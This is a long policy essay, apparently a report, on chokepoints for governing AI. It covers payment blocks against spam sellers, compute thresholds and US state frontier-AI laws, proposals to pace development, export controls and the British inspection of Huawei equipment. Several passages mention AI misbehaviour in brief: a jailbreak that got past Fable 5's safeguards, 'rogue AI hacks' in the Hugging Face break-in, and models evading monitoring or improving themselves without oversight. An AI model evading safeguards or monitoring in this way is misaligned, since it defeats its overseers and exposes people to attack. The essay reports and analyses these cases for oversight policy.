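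The researchers doubted that anyone could persuade the sellers' banks to act quickly, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries. They suggested that American banks, which issue many of the customers' cards, could keep a list of the sellers' banks and refuse certain online payments to them. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date, and the American banks could block a new account faster than a seller could open one. This was a good argument, but the study had measured which banks sellers used when few people were trying to stop them, so it could not show how many other banks would take the business under pressure.

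### What happened when payments stopped

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers, and the owners of famous brands began to report sellers' accounts to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years in *Priceless* (2012). They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained data on about 170 complaints. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

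The sellers often did not. The researchers looked at what happened after an account went out of use:

| Outcome | Medicines, after a complaint (32 accounts) | Pirated software, after a complaint (16 accounts) | Both, without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 3 | 2 | 67 |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 25 | 8 | 84 |
| Researchers could not buy again | 4 | 6 | 34 |

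Sellers of medicines carried on in 28 of 32 cases, so by the formula's crude measure about 88 per cent switched. Across both products, the researchers could not buy again in 21 per cent of cases where an account closed after a complaint, only slightly more than the 18 per cent where it closed without one. But complaints pushed many more sellers to a new bank. Moving could cost a programme more than $1 million, because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue and may keep it when they close the account.

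Pirated software fared worse because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and complained about each new account. If 10 of 16 sellers survived each round, as in the table, about a tenth would be left after five rounds, though sixteen cases are too few to treat this as a forecast. On a Russian-language forum, one participant soon announced that all the programmes selling software had closed. But at least two had kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

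The sellers of medicines also learned to avoid detection. In 2010 they labelled close to 90 per cent of their card payments correctly, but by the last two months of the study almost 70 per cent had a false label, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some programmes telephoned customers or demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which drove away real customers too. One advertiser complained that only about a tenth of orders now went through. In a later talk, McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators. A regulator who measures the share caught only at the start will therefore probably overestimate the share caught later.

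McCoy and colleagues conclude that payments were a good target, but only for someone who knew all the programmes and kept up the pressure. Their evidence supports this conclusion better than the idea that a chokepoint works by itself.

### Three common errors

A large market share doesn't necessarily give an actor leverage, though people looking for points of control often assume it does. NauNet had a large share of the spammers' domains but almost no leverage, because a new domain cost so little. A company that reaches only 30 per cent of a risky activity, catches 90 per cent of that and loses 20 per cent to switching has an effect of 0.216 (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8). That is three times the effect of the larger company whose users can turn to open-weight models. Some shares, such as the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads, don't measure control, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

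Another error is to ignore that users can switch, or to assume that they will switch only to a similar company. In 2005 film studios won a US Supreme Court case against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain found that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. Newer programs let users connect directly to one another, so there was often no central service left to sue. Zittrain expected governments to turn next to the programmers, and perhaps to require software that its makers could alter or recall after installation. Such a requirement would come too late for open-weight models already in circulation.

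A company that can prevent harm may still have no reason to do so. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that accountants, law firms and investment banks depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch. They may care more about escaping liability than about preventing fraud, and when several of them work on one deal, they may miss problems that are no one's job to catch. A cloud provider has the same conflict of interest, since it loses a paying customer whenever it closes an account.

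Badly designed liability can make this worse. In 1991 a US court cleared the online service CompuServe of responsibility for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it believed that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. Four years later, another court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened messages to keep the service suitable for families. The rulings gave other companies a reason to look less closely at what users posted. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, but an AI law could easily repeat the problem if it punished only integrators that kept logs and found faults.

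A duty to report suspicions might help, as it has against money laundering. Tuch examines a proposal that would protect gatekeepers from liability if they reported suspicious clients to a regulator. Broad protection would give them little reason to keep checking after filing a report, but with narrow protection the report would be an extra burden and could even be used against them as proof that they had seen a warning sign. Tuch supports the proposal anyway, and suggests that gatekeepers on the same deal should also share information. Such sharing would suit AI supply chains, where the evidence is just as scattered.

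### The cost of success

A chokepoint that works against criminals will also work against other people. If a lawful business cannot replace Visa or Mastercard, mistakenly refusing to process its payments could close it. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of companies that withdraw payment and advertising services, warns that these companies may harm lawful sites by accident or on purpose.

Governments can also use such companies to avoid limits on their own powers. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes how copyright and trademark owners failed to get a law or court ruling that would make card networks enforce their rights. Pressure from the executive branch then led to a voluntary agreement with much the same purpose. A website that loses payment services under a private agreement may have no public decision to challenge.

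Private rules can also go further than the law. The standards Mastercard introduced for adult websites in October 2021 covered illegal material, but also barred sites from drawing traffic with content "otherwise in violation of the Mastercard standards", according to the *Free Speech Coalition's Mastercard Impact Report*. The coalition represents the adult industry and has an obvious interest, but the wording does extend to legal material. Payment companies have since put pressure on websites that host AI models. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that must police their business partners, warns that a poorly designed duty to do so creates "unaccountable authority". A law that gives an AI company the power to exclude others could reduce this danger by stating the permitted grounds, requiring written reasons, and allowing appeals to someone outside the company.

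A country can use its leverage to coerce others. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign companies, including some that might have no presence in America. It could do so largely because those companies relied on a financial network centred on America. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". A government that used AI services in the same way would give foreign customers a strong reason to find suppliers beyond its reach, and its safety rules would no longer cover those who left.

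## Checking what compute and laboratory controls still reach

Advanced AI chips resemble the few banks that handled the spammers' payments. Anyone training a frontier model needs thousands of them, few companies can make them, and a buyer who loses one supplier cannot easily find another. Many proposals for governing AI therefore start with compute, and California uses it to decide which developers have legal duties. Controls on compute can still reach the largest training runs and limit how much AI a country runs. They do much less to stop people from obtaining a particular dangerous ability, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year.

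### Why compute became the favoured point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, often without leaving a trace, but chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern:

- Outsiders can detect large numbers of them, because a big data centre needs a conspicuous building, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity.
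- Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to supply chips, and two people cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once.
- Inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations they could have performed.
- Few firms make them. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but Rhodium Group points out that these companies depend on foreign manufacturers and on equipment that sometimes has only one supplier.

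Counting chips is useful because a large training run needs so many that it would be hard to hide. For a rough estimate, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. One chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so training a model that takes 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months.

Export controls rely on the power to exclude buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips and renting computing time from cloud providers abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

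Training-compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers by the number of operations used to train them. They spare small developers from rules meant for large ones, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. But training takes place in a data centre the developer owns or rents, so a regulator depends on honest records unless it can inspect the data centre.

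On-chip mechanisms would build some of the checking into the hardware. For example, a chip could answer a timed signal from a trusted server. If the answer arrived within ten milliseconds, the chip could be no more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Other designs would make a chip record its workload or stop working without a renewed licence. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that such features would keep dangerous models from terrorists. She finds them more promising for verifying an agreement between the United States and China, although they would need much engineering work first. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips each side owned with its records of what the chips had done.

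### What three states require of laboratories

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, as the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

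New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table draws on two summaries from 2026, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Reports of serious incidents | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers |
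| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

The laws mainly produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a response to a dilemma, since early rules may lock in bad policy but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules do.

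California's legislators weakened the bill's checks before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they removed independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. Instead, a state department recommends each year whether legislators should update the definitions.

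The Hugging Face break-in soon tested SB 53. OpenAI is the kind of company the law covers, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A law can therefore cover the right laboratory and still miss an incident if its reporting threshold is too high. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

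These duties would do little for the imaginary hospital and its scheduling agent. Neither the integrator nor the hospital trains a frontier model. Moonshot AI, which made the model, would come under SB 53 only if it had used more than 10^26 operations in training, and California would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China.

### How the 10^26 line is eroding

The threshold is also becoming less effective at covering American laboratories. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits better algorithms and argues that compute alone is no longer an adequate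 guide to what a model can do.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training a single model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. A newer competitor that used equally efficient methods and kept every model below that threshold could sell AI close to the best in the world and have no obligations under the law.

The disclosure immediately raised concern about international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the laboratory had not just moved its compute to a later stage of training. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough to do so, a hidden project becomes easier to run, and a pause cannot safely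 last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found in 2026 cut the requirement to a third. A rival would then still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successor. These are one outsider's estimates, but he identifies what matters for verification, which is how much compute the dangerous abilities need rather than how much an average commercial model uses.

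Even if a threshold is right on the day it becomes law, it slowly stops covering the ability it was meant to catch. Suppose a model first gains some dangerous ability at 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result by a constant factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the same ability needs

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

operations. Estimates of *g* vary. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, while threefold is a more cautious assumption. The table adds the number of chips that would be needed for a 90-day run, using the same chip as before.

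| Years later | Threefold gains: operations | Chips | Sixfold gains: operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After three years of sixfold gains, a project that once filled a large data centre would need about nineteen servers of the kind at Hokkaido University Hospital. The calculation assumes steady progress and identical gains for every ability, and neither is certain. Better chips would further reduce the number of servers. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but at 4.6 × 10^23 it would also cover many developers whose models do nothing dangerous.

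Other techniques weaken the link between a model's training compute and its abilities:

- Inference scaling gives a finished model more computing time for each task. Britain's AI Security Institute reports, in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute changes how difficult a task it can solve. Results that the institute published in March 2026 suggest that modest limits understate what models can do in cyber security. A threshold based on training ignores this extra compute, and a safety test with a small budget may miss the ability altogether.
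- Distillation lets a weaker model benefit from a stronger one's expensive training, which does not appear in the weaker model's own count. Rhodium Group lists distillation among the ways in which Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips.
- Distributed training splits a run between several sites that exchange updates only occasionally. It doesn't reduce the total number of operations and usually wastes some, but it replaces one conspicuous cluster with several smaller ones. A regulator that counts operations could still catch it from honest records. An inspector looking for large buildings might not.

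Laboratories also use compute for experiments, failed runs and other work that a finished model's operation count leaves out. A laboratory's total compute may therefore remain a good guide to whether it can advance the frontier, even after the compute behind each model no longer is.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In late 2026 the laboratories began to propose other measures. They wanted to slow development enough for safety work to keep up, and above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

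In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half, since e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5.

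Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on a limit on loss and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then set another limit. Loss has an advantage over an operation count because it reflects improvements in algorithms.

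OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Other indicators of ability didn't speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

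Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response but objected to using loss as the main limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Developers who reached a limit on loss could therefore use more reinforcement learning, which might create its own safety problems. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI.

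Comparing laboratories would also be difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, with a total loss of 1.4, the one that splits it into two tokens averages 0.7 and the one that splits it into four averages 0.35. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

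Another approach limits how laboratories divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips and classify it by purpose, such as serving customers, safety research or making models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company that now spends 66 per cent of its compute on making models more capable would cut that share to 20 per cent and use 51 per cent to serve customers.

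This plan depends on companies honestly classifying how they use their chips. A company could describe capability research as something else or move it to chips outside the audit. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown against determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Slowing frontier research could also speed up the spread of existing models, because chips withdrawn from research would be free to serve customers.

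Anthropic has endorsed part of the idea. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, set speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the company has put off its next pretraining run until January 2027 and adopted an experimental 14-day wait for research that expands AI capabilities, and that it wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

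On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require large developers to publish independently verified compute reports every month. The bill would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

Amodei rejects a complete pause and wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls that hold back Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. China's participation matters either way, because the shortest lag in Rhodium Group's comparison of American and Chinese models is three months, and a 90-day wait that applied only in the United States could erase a lead that short.

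### Two kinds of target

Whether these tools are still useful depends on their aim. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target concerns the strongest models at a given time, for example how close they are to automating AI research. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, no matter how many stronger models exist.

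Training the best model has tended to cost more over time and requires large clusters, so few organisations can do it, while reproducing an existing ability gets cheaper. Toner observes that a task may need a world-class cluster at first and only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. However, Kaplan's figures show that some models that advanced the frontier were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The laboratories that made them still had far more compute than most organisations.

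| Aim | Kind of target | What controls on compute can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Know who is training the strongest models | Frontier | Find owners of large clusters, if regulators look at total compute as well as single models |
| Limit how many countries can compete at the frontier | Frontier | Raise costs and cause delays through export controls |
| Verify an agreement to slow development | Frontier | Check declared chips and workloads, with less protection against small hidden clusters as methods improve |
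| Keep a known dangerous ability from criminals | Fixed capability | Delay its spread for months or perhaps a few years |

Laboratory laws follow the same pattern. Regulators can use them to learn what a new model can do and whether its maker is keeping control of it, which no downstream company could tell them, but the laws cannot stop someone else from reaching the same ability two years later with fewer chips.

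### Is one chokepoint enough?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue against trying to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Such a policy depends on one chokepoint, so a single technical advance that made training cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on the policy and neglected other defences.

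They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for those weapons, yet preventing their spread has still taken treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Chips are a partial exception, but the essay points out that export controls on them do little while anyone can download a nearly equivalent model or use one online.

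A government determined to succeed would therefore need ever stronger powers. It might begin with chips, then license model releases, ban open weights and restrict what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

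Toner agrees that permanent restriction would be intrusive and ineffective, but she sees value in delay. After an ability first appears in a frontier model, there is an "adaptation buffer" before it reaches freely available models, during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Governments can lengthen this buffer by slightly slowing a model's spread or by forecasting the danger sooner.

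Suppose hospitals need twelve months to replace software that a new model can break into, and open-weight models catch up in four. The hospitals are exposed for eight months. Delaying the open-weight models by another four months halves that period. But if nobody starts replacing the software, the delay only postpones an attack.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing them before release could give defenders more time. Their objection defeats a plan to keep an ability secret for good, but it is much weaker against a plan to hold it back for six months while defenders fix specific weaknesses. Toner admits that a buffer could be too short, especially if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation better at hacking. Inference scaling could do this, since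 it gets more from a model without changing its weights.

Neither side's argument removes the case for controls on frontier models. Toner is less confident that people could adapt to losing control of an AI system more capable than they are, because they have no experience of such a problem. For that risk, the few laboratories with very large computing clusters are still a useful place to start oversight.

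### Chips as a limit on deployment

If advantage comes from deployment, compute may matter in a different way, because a government that cannot stop a model from being copied might still affect how many copies can run at once.

The Hokkaido server uses eight processors to answer sixteen requests at a time, or half a processor per request. At that rate, a million agents working simultaneously would need 500,000 processors, about sixteen times as many as the 10^26 training run in the earlier example. A commercial service with a smaller model and better software could use far fewer. Ten million agents would still need about ten times as many processors as one million, although adding agents doesn't require training the model again. An economy that depended on AI agents would therefore need a large and continuing supply of processors.

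China offers the best evidence that a shortage of chips matters. Rhodium Group finds that American restrictions keep the total computing power of China's AI data centres well below that of the American industry. China's leading model developers have repeatedly described limited compute as a central obstacle to competing at the frontier. They can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil American models, but the United States could tighten its rules on all three. Rhodium Group concludes that to compete in computing power, China will ultimately have to build its own complete supply chain for AI chips.

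The same export controls may have helped create a world where advantage comes from deployment, which they are poorly suited to govern. Rhodium Group argues that they encouraged China to concentrate on cheap, efficient open-weight models and their use in industry. China had other reasons to do this, including its strength in manufacturing, so the controls are probably only part of the explanation. But although they were meant to preserve an American lead at the frontier, they seem to have given foreign competitors a stronger reason to make models that run on fewer chips.

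Controls on advanced chips would also miss much of what AI does in physical machines. Robots, vehicles and sensors also need older chips, batteries and magnets, and China dominates the supply of several of these. It could retaliate against tighter American controls by withholding them.

A shortage of chips limits total AI use more than any particular use. It might prevent a company from running a million agents, but a fraudster could still run ten. To single out the fraudster, a government would need help from further down the supply chain, such as a cloud firm that rents out the chips.

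### The suspension of Fable 5

A government can also restrict access to a finished model. Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos, had heavy safeguards to stop users from exploiting Mythos's ability to break into software. Days after its launch in 2026, someone discovered a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to Rhodium Group, this led to an abrupt shutdown under export controls that cut off all users, not only those abroad.

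The episode shows how much power a government can have over a closed model. Customers reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's service, so one shutdown could end everyone's access at once. No government could have done the same to Kimi K2.6 after its release. If the aim was to stop people from using the jailbreak on Fable 5, the shutdown covered every user, so no one had to identify the dangerous ones.

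Because the chokepoint worked, it also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, along with anyone who meant to misuse the model. Rhodium Group describes a backlash from industry and from "middle powers", countries that depend on technology from the United States or China. Many came to see closed frontier models as overpriced and as a threat to national independence, since a foreign decision could cut off access overnight. Demands grew for governments not to restrict open-weight models.

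Companies had alternatives, since many already routed simple work to cheap open-weight models and could run sensitive jobs on their own machines. Rhodium Group links the backlash to a wider move towards this arrangement, though companies were already moving that way because of lower prices. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, but a company that has moved its routine work to its own servers would be less disrupted by another suspension.

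A government would have gentler options in a similar case. It could ask the laboratory to block the functions that the jailbreak exposed, or keep access open for customers whose identity and purpose the laboratory had checked. The White House has begun to set terms for giving trusted partners access to powerful cyber models. Such access would let a hospital's security team keep using the model to repair its systems while the laboratory fixed the safeguards for everyone else.

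## Telecom: equipment authorisation, operator duties and supplier bans

Phone networks depend on equipment that only a few companies make, and two of the largest, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese. An operator that installs their equipment relies on them for repairs and software updates for years. Western officials have long worried that China's government could use this dependence to spy on calls or shut networks down. They have tried inspecting the equipment, regulating the operators, blocking new products and paying for the removal of old ones, so telecom offers more evidence than most industries about how such measures work.

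### How Huawei and ZTE became hard to avoid

Both companies grew in a huge home market where foreign rivals found it increasingly hard to sell. Rhodium Group explains that large, protected demand lets Chinese companies cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger factories. For example, if developing a base station costs $1 billion, a company that sells ten million units must recover $100 on each, while one that sells a million must recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less abroad even if its engineers are no better.

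Chinese state banks also offered tens of billions of dollars in credit to help foreign operators buy the equipment. An operator in a poor country could get the network, the engineers to install and maintain it, and the loan to pay for it in one package. Western manufacturers could match the equipment more easily than the financing.

China and the G7+ countries now each dominate their own protected markets, though European operators still use a lot of Huawei equipment. Rhodium Group expects China's position to be strongest in the aspiring manufacturing centres of the Global South.

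Governments that wanted less of this equipment could choose which companies bore the burden, and only some of their tools affected equipment already in use.

| Tool | Who has to act | Effect on equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The supplier, which opens its code and products | Finds faults, one version at a time |
| Operator duties | The companies that run networks | Requires them to manage its risks |
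| Equipment authorisation | Makers and importers of new models | None |
| Removal | The companies that run networks | Takes it out |

### The inspectors in Banbury

Britain tested whether deep access to a supplier could make its products safe enough to use. BT, the country's largest operator, used Huawei equipment widely in its network backbone, according to The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018). In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

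Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An Oversight Board supervised it from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, later chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere in the centre's work.

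The board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it was satisfied that the work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. By 2018 it could give only "limited assurance", and it gave the same rating in its *Annual Report 2020*.

That report covers 2019, when a staff of about 39 completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger deployments. Their first difficulty was confirming that they were inspecting the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other software turns it into the binary code that a machine runs. An inspector who has read the source code can't be sure what a base station is running unless it matches the binary code there, a property called binary equivalence. The centre first tried to show this in 2011 and failed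 because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code. The inspectors had managed it for one product by 2018 and for eight product builds by the end of 2019. Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain rather than a normal part of its software development.

Inspectors had much more work because Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, separated by very large patches. Huawei claimed that all five came from one global product line but gave the NCSC no evidence of this, so the inspectors couldn't rely on anyone else's analysis of the product.

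Many of the faults they found were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors that an attacker might trigger over a public connection. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed lines, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei issued a patch on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC thought this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

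Many circuit boards in British networks ran an operating system that was about to lose its maker's mainstream support. Work to fix them began only 18 months after the NCSC pointed this out. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards by the end of 2019. According to the oversight board's *Annual Report 2021*, they dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do.

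The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. It described them as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit, though it knew of no one who had done so in Britain. The centre reported far more faults in 2019 than in 2018, which the NCSC attributed to better inspection and some especially bad components rather than a decline in Huawei's products. A count of faults is therefore a poor measure of quality. Britain had no such centre for Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, so these reports can't be used to judge whether the rivals' equipment was any better.

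Inspectors could get faults repaired without changing the process that produced them. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, and the NCSC knew the equipment well enough to direct emergency repairs. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software that year, although the company had promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion transforming how it made software.

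They also depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020 the company was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware they requested, though the board found that this did no harm. Reporting faults was also risky, because the centre normally told the NCSC, the operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, including one in 2019, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until British networks were protected.

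Even if Huawei's code had been perfect, the company could still send a harmful update later, perhaps on its government's orders, and no inspection of today's product can rule that out.

### How an American chip rule changed British policy

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using suppliers it considered high-risk, within limits. One condition for Huawei was that the centre's work continued. But in July the government told operators to stop buying certain Huawei products and to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027.

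The United States prompted the change when it widened its foreign direct product rule in May 2020. The rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign products around different chips, and the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of them. The board's two reports record no sudden discovery in Banbury that would explain the change.

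The inspectors had already seen a smaller version of this problem. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List of organisations subject to trade restrictions, and Huawei began to replace American components. When the centre examined the first modified products, it found that it would need to put more effort into analysing hardware. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that this might limit how many products the centre could analyse, and so how many products operators could use.

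American sanctions also made the existing equipment harder to manage. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the Entity List too and had trouble getting some of its testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company. The listing probably also restricted Huawei's access to support for the old operating system, which left British networks more exposed while the boards were still in place.

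American officials had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, so the chip rule may not have been the only reason for the decision. But the rule, which applied far up the supply chain, still changed what British phone companies could buy, because it undermined the inspections that had made the equipment acceptable. Any regulator that relies on testing a foreign product has the same weakness if the supplier may suddenly have to change its components.

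### Duties on operators

Britain then regulated the companies that used the equipment. The Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which became law in November 2021, gave operators security duties covering equipment from every supplier. It also let the government issue directions about particular suppliers. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the NCSC expected the new duties to improve all suppliers' equipment, presumably because operators would refuse products that put them in breach of the law.

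Operators are convenient to regulate because there are few large ones, they need permission to use the radio spectrum, and they know where their equipment is. They can also reduce the danger from a fault that the supplier hasn't fixed. Most British operators had designed their networks to make it hard for outsiders to communicate with equipment the public didn't need to reach, and the NCSC thought this made the faults found in Banbury harder to exploit. Operators pay for such precautions and probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

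A duty on operators can also make their networks less secure. Many countries require operators to build in a way for police to intercept calls lawfully, and intruders have broken into networks and used that access. A law that required special access to AI systems, even for a good purpose, would create the same kind of target.

### Blocking new models and removing old ones

As a first step, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred carriers in 2019 from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a national security threat. Carriers could still buy the equipment with their own money.

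Equipment authorisation closed more of the market. Most devices that transmit radio signals need the FCC's approval before they can be sold in the United States. This is a form of type approval, an official certification that a product's design meets set rules. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, and in November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment on that list, including Huawei's and ZTE's telecom products. The rule costs the government little, and the government can enforce it against foreign manufacturers without going to a foreign court, because they need the approval to sell. But the rule doesn't remove equipment that is already installed, such as old base stations.

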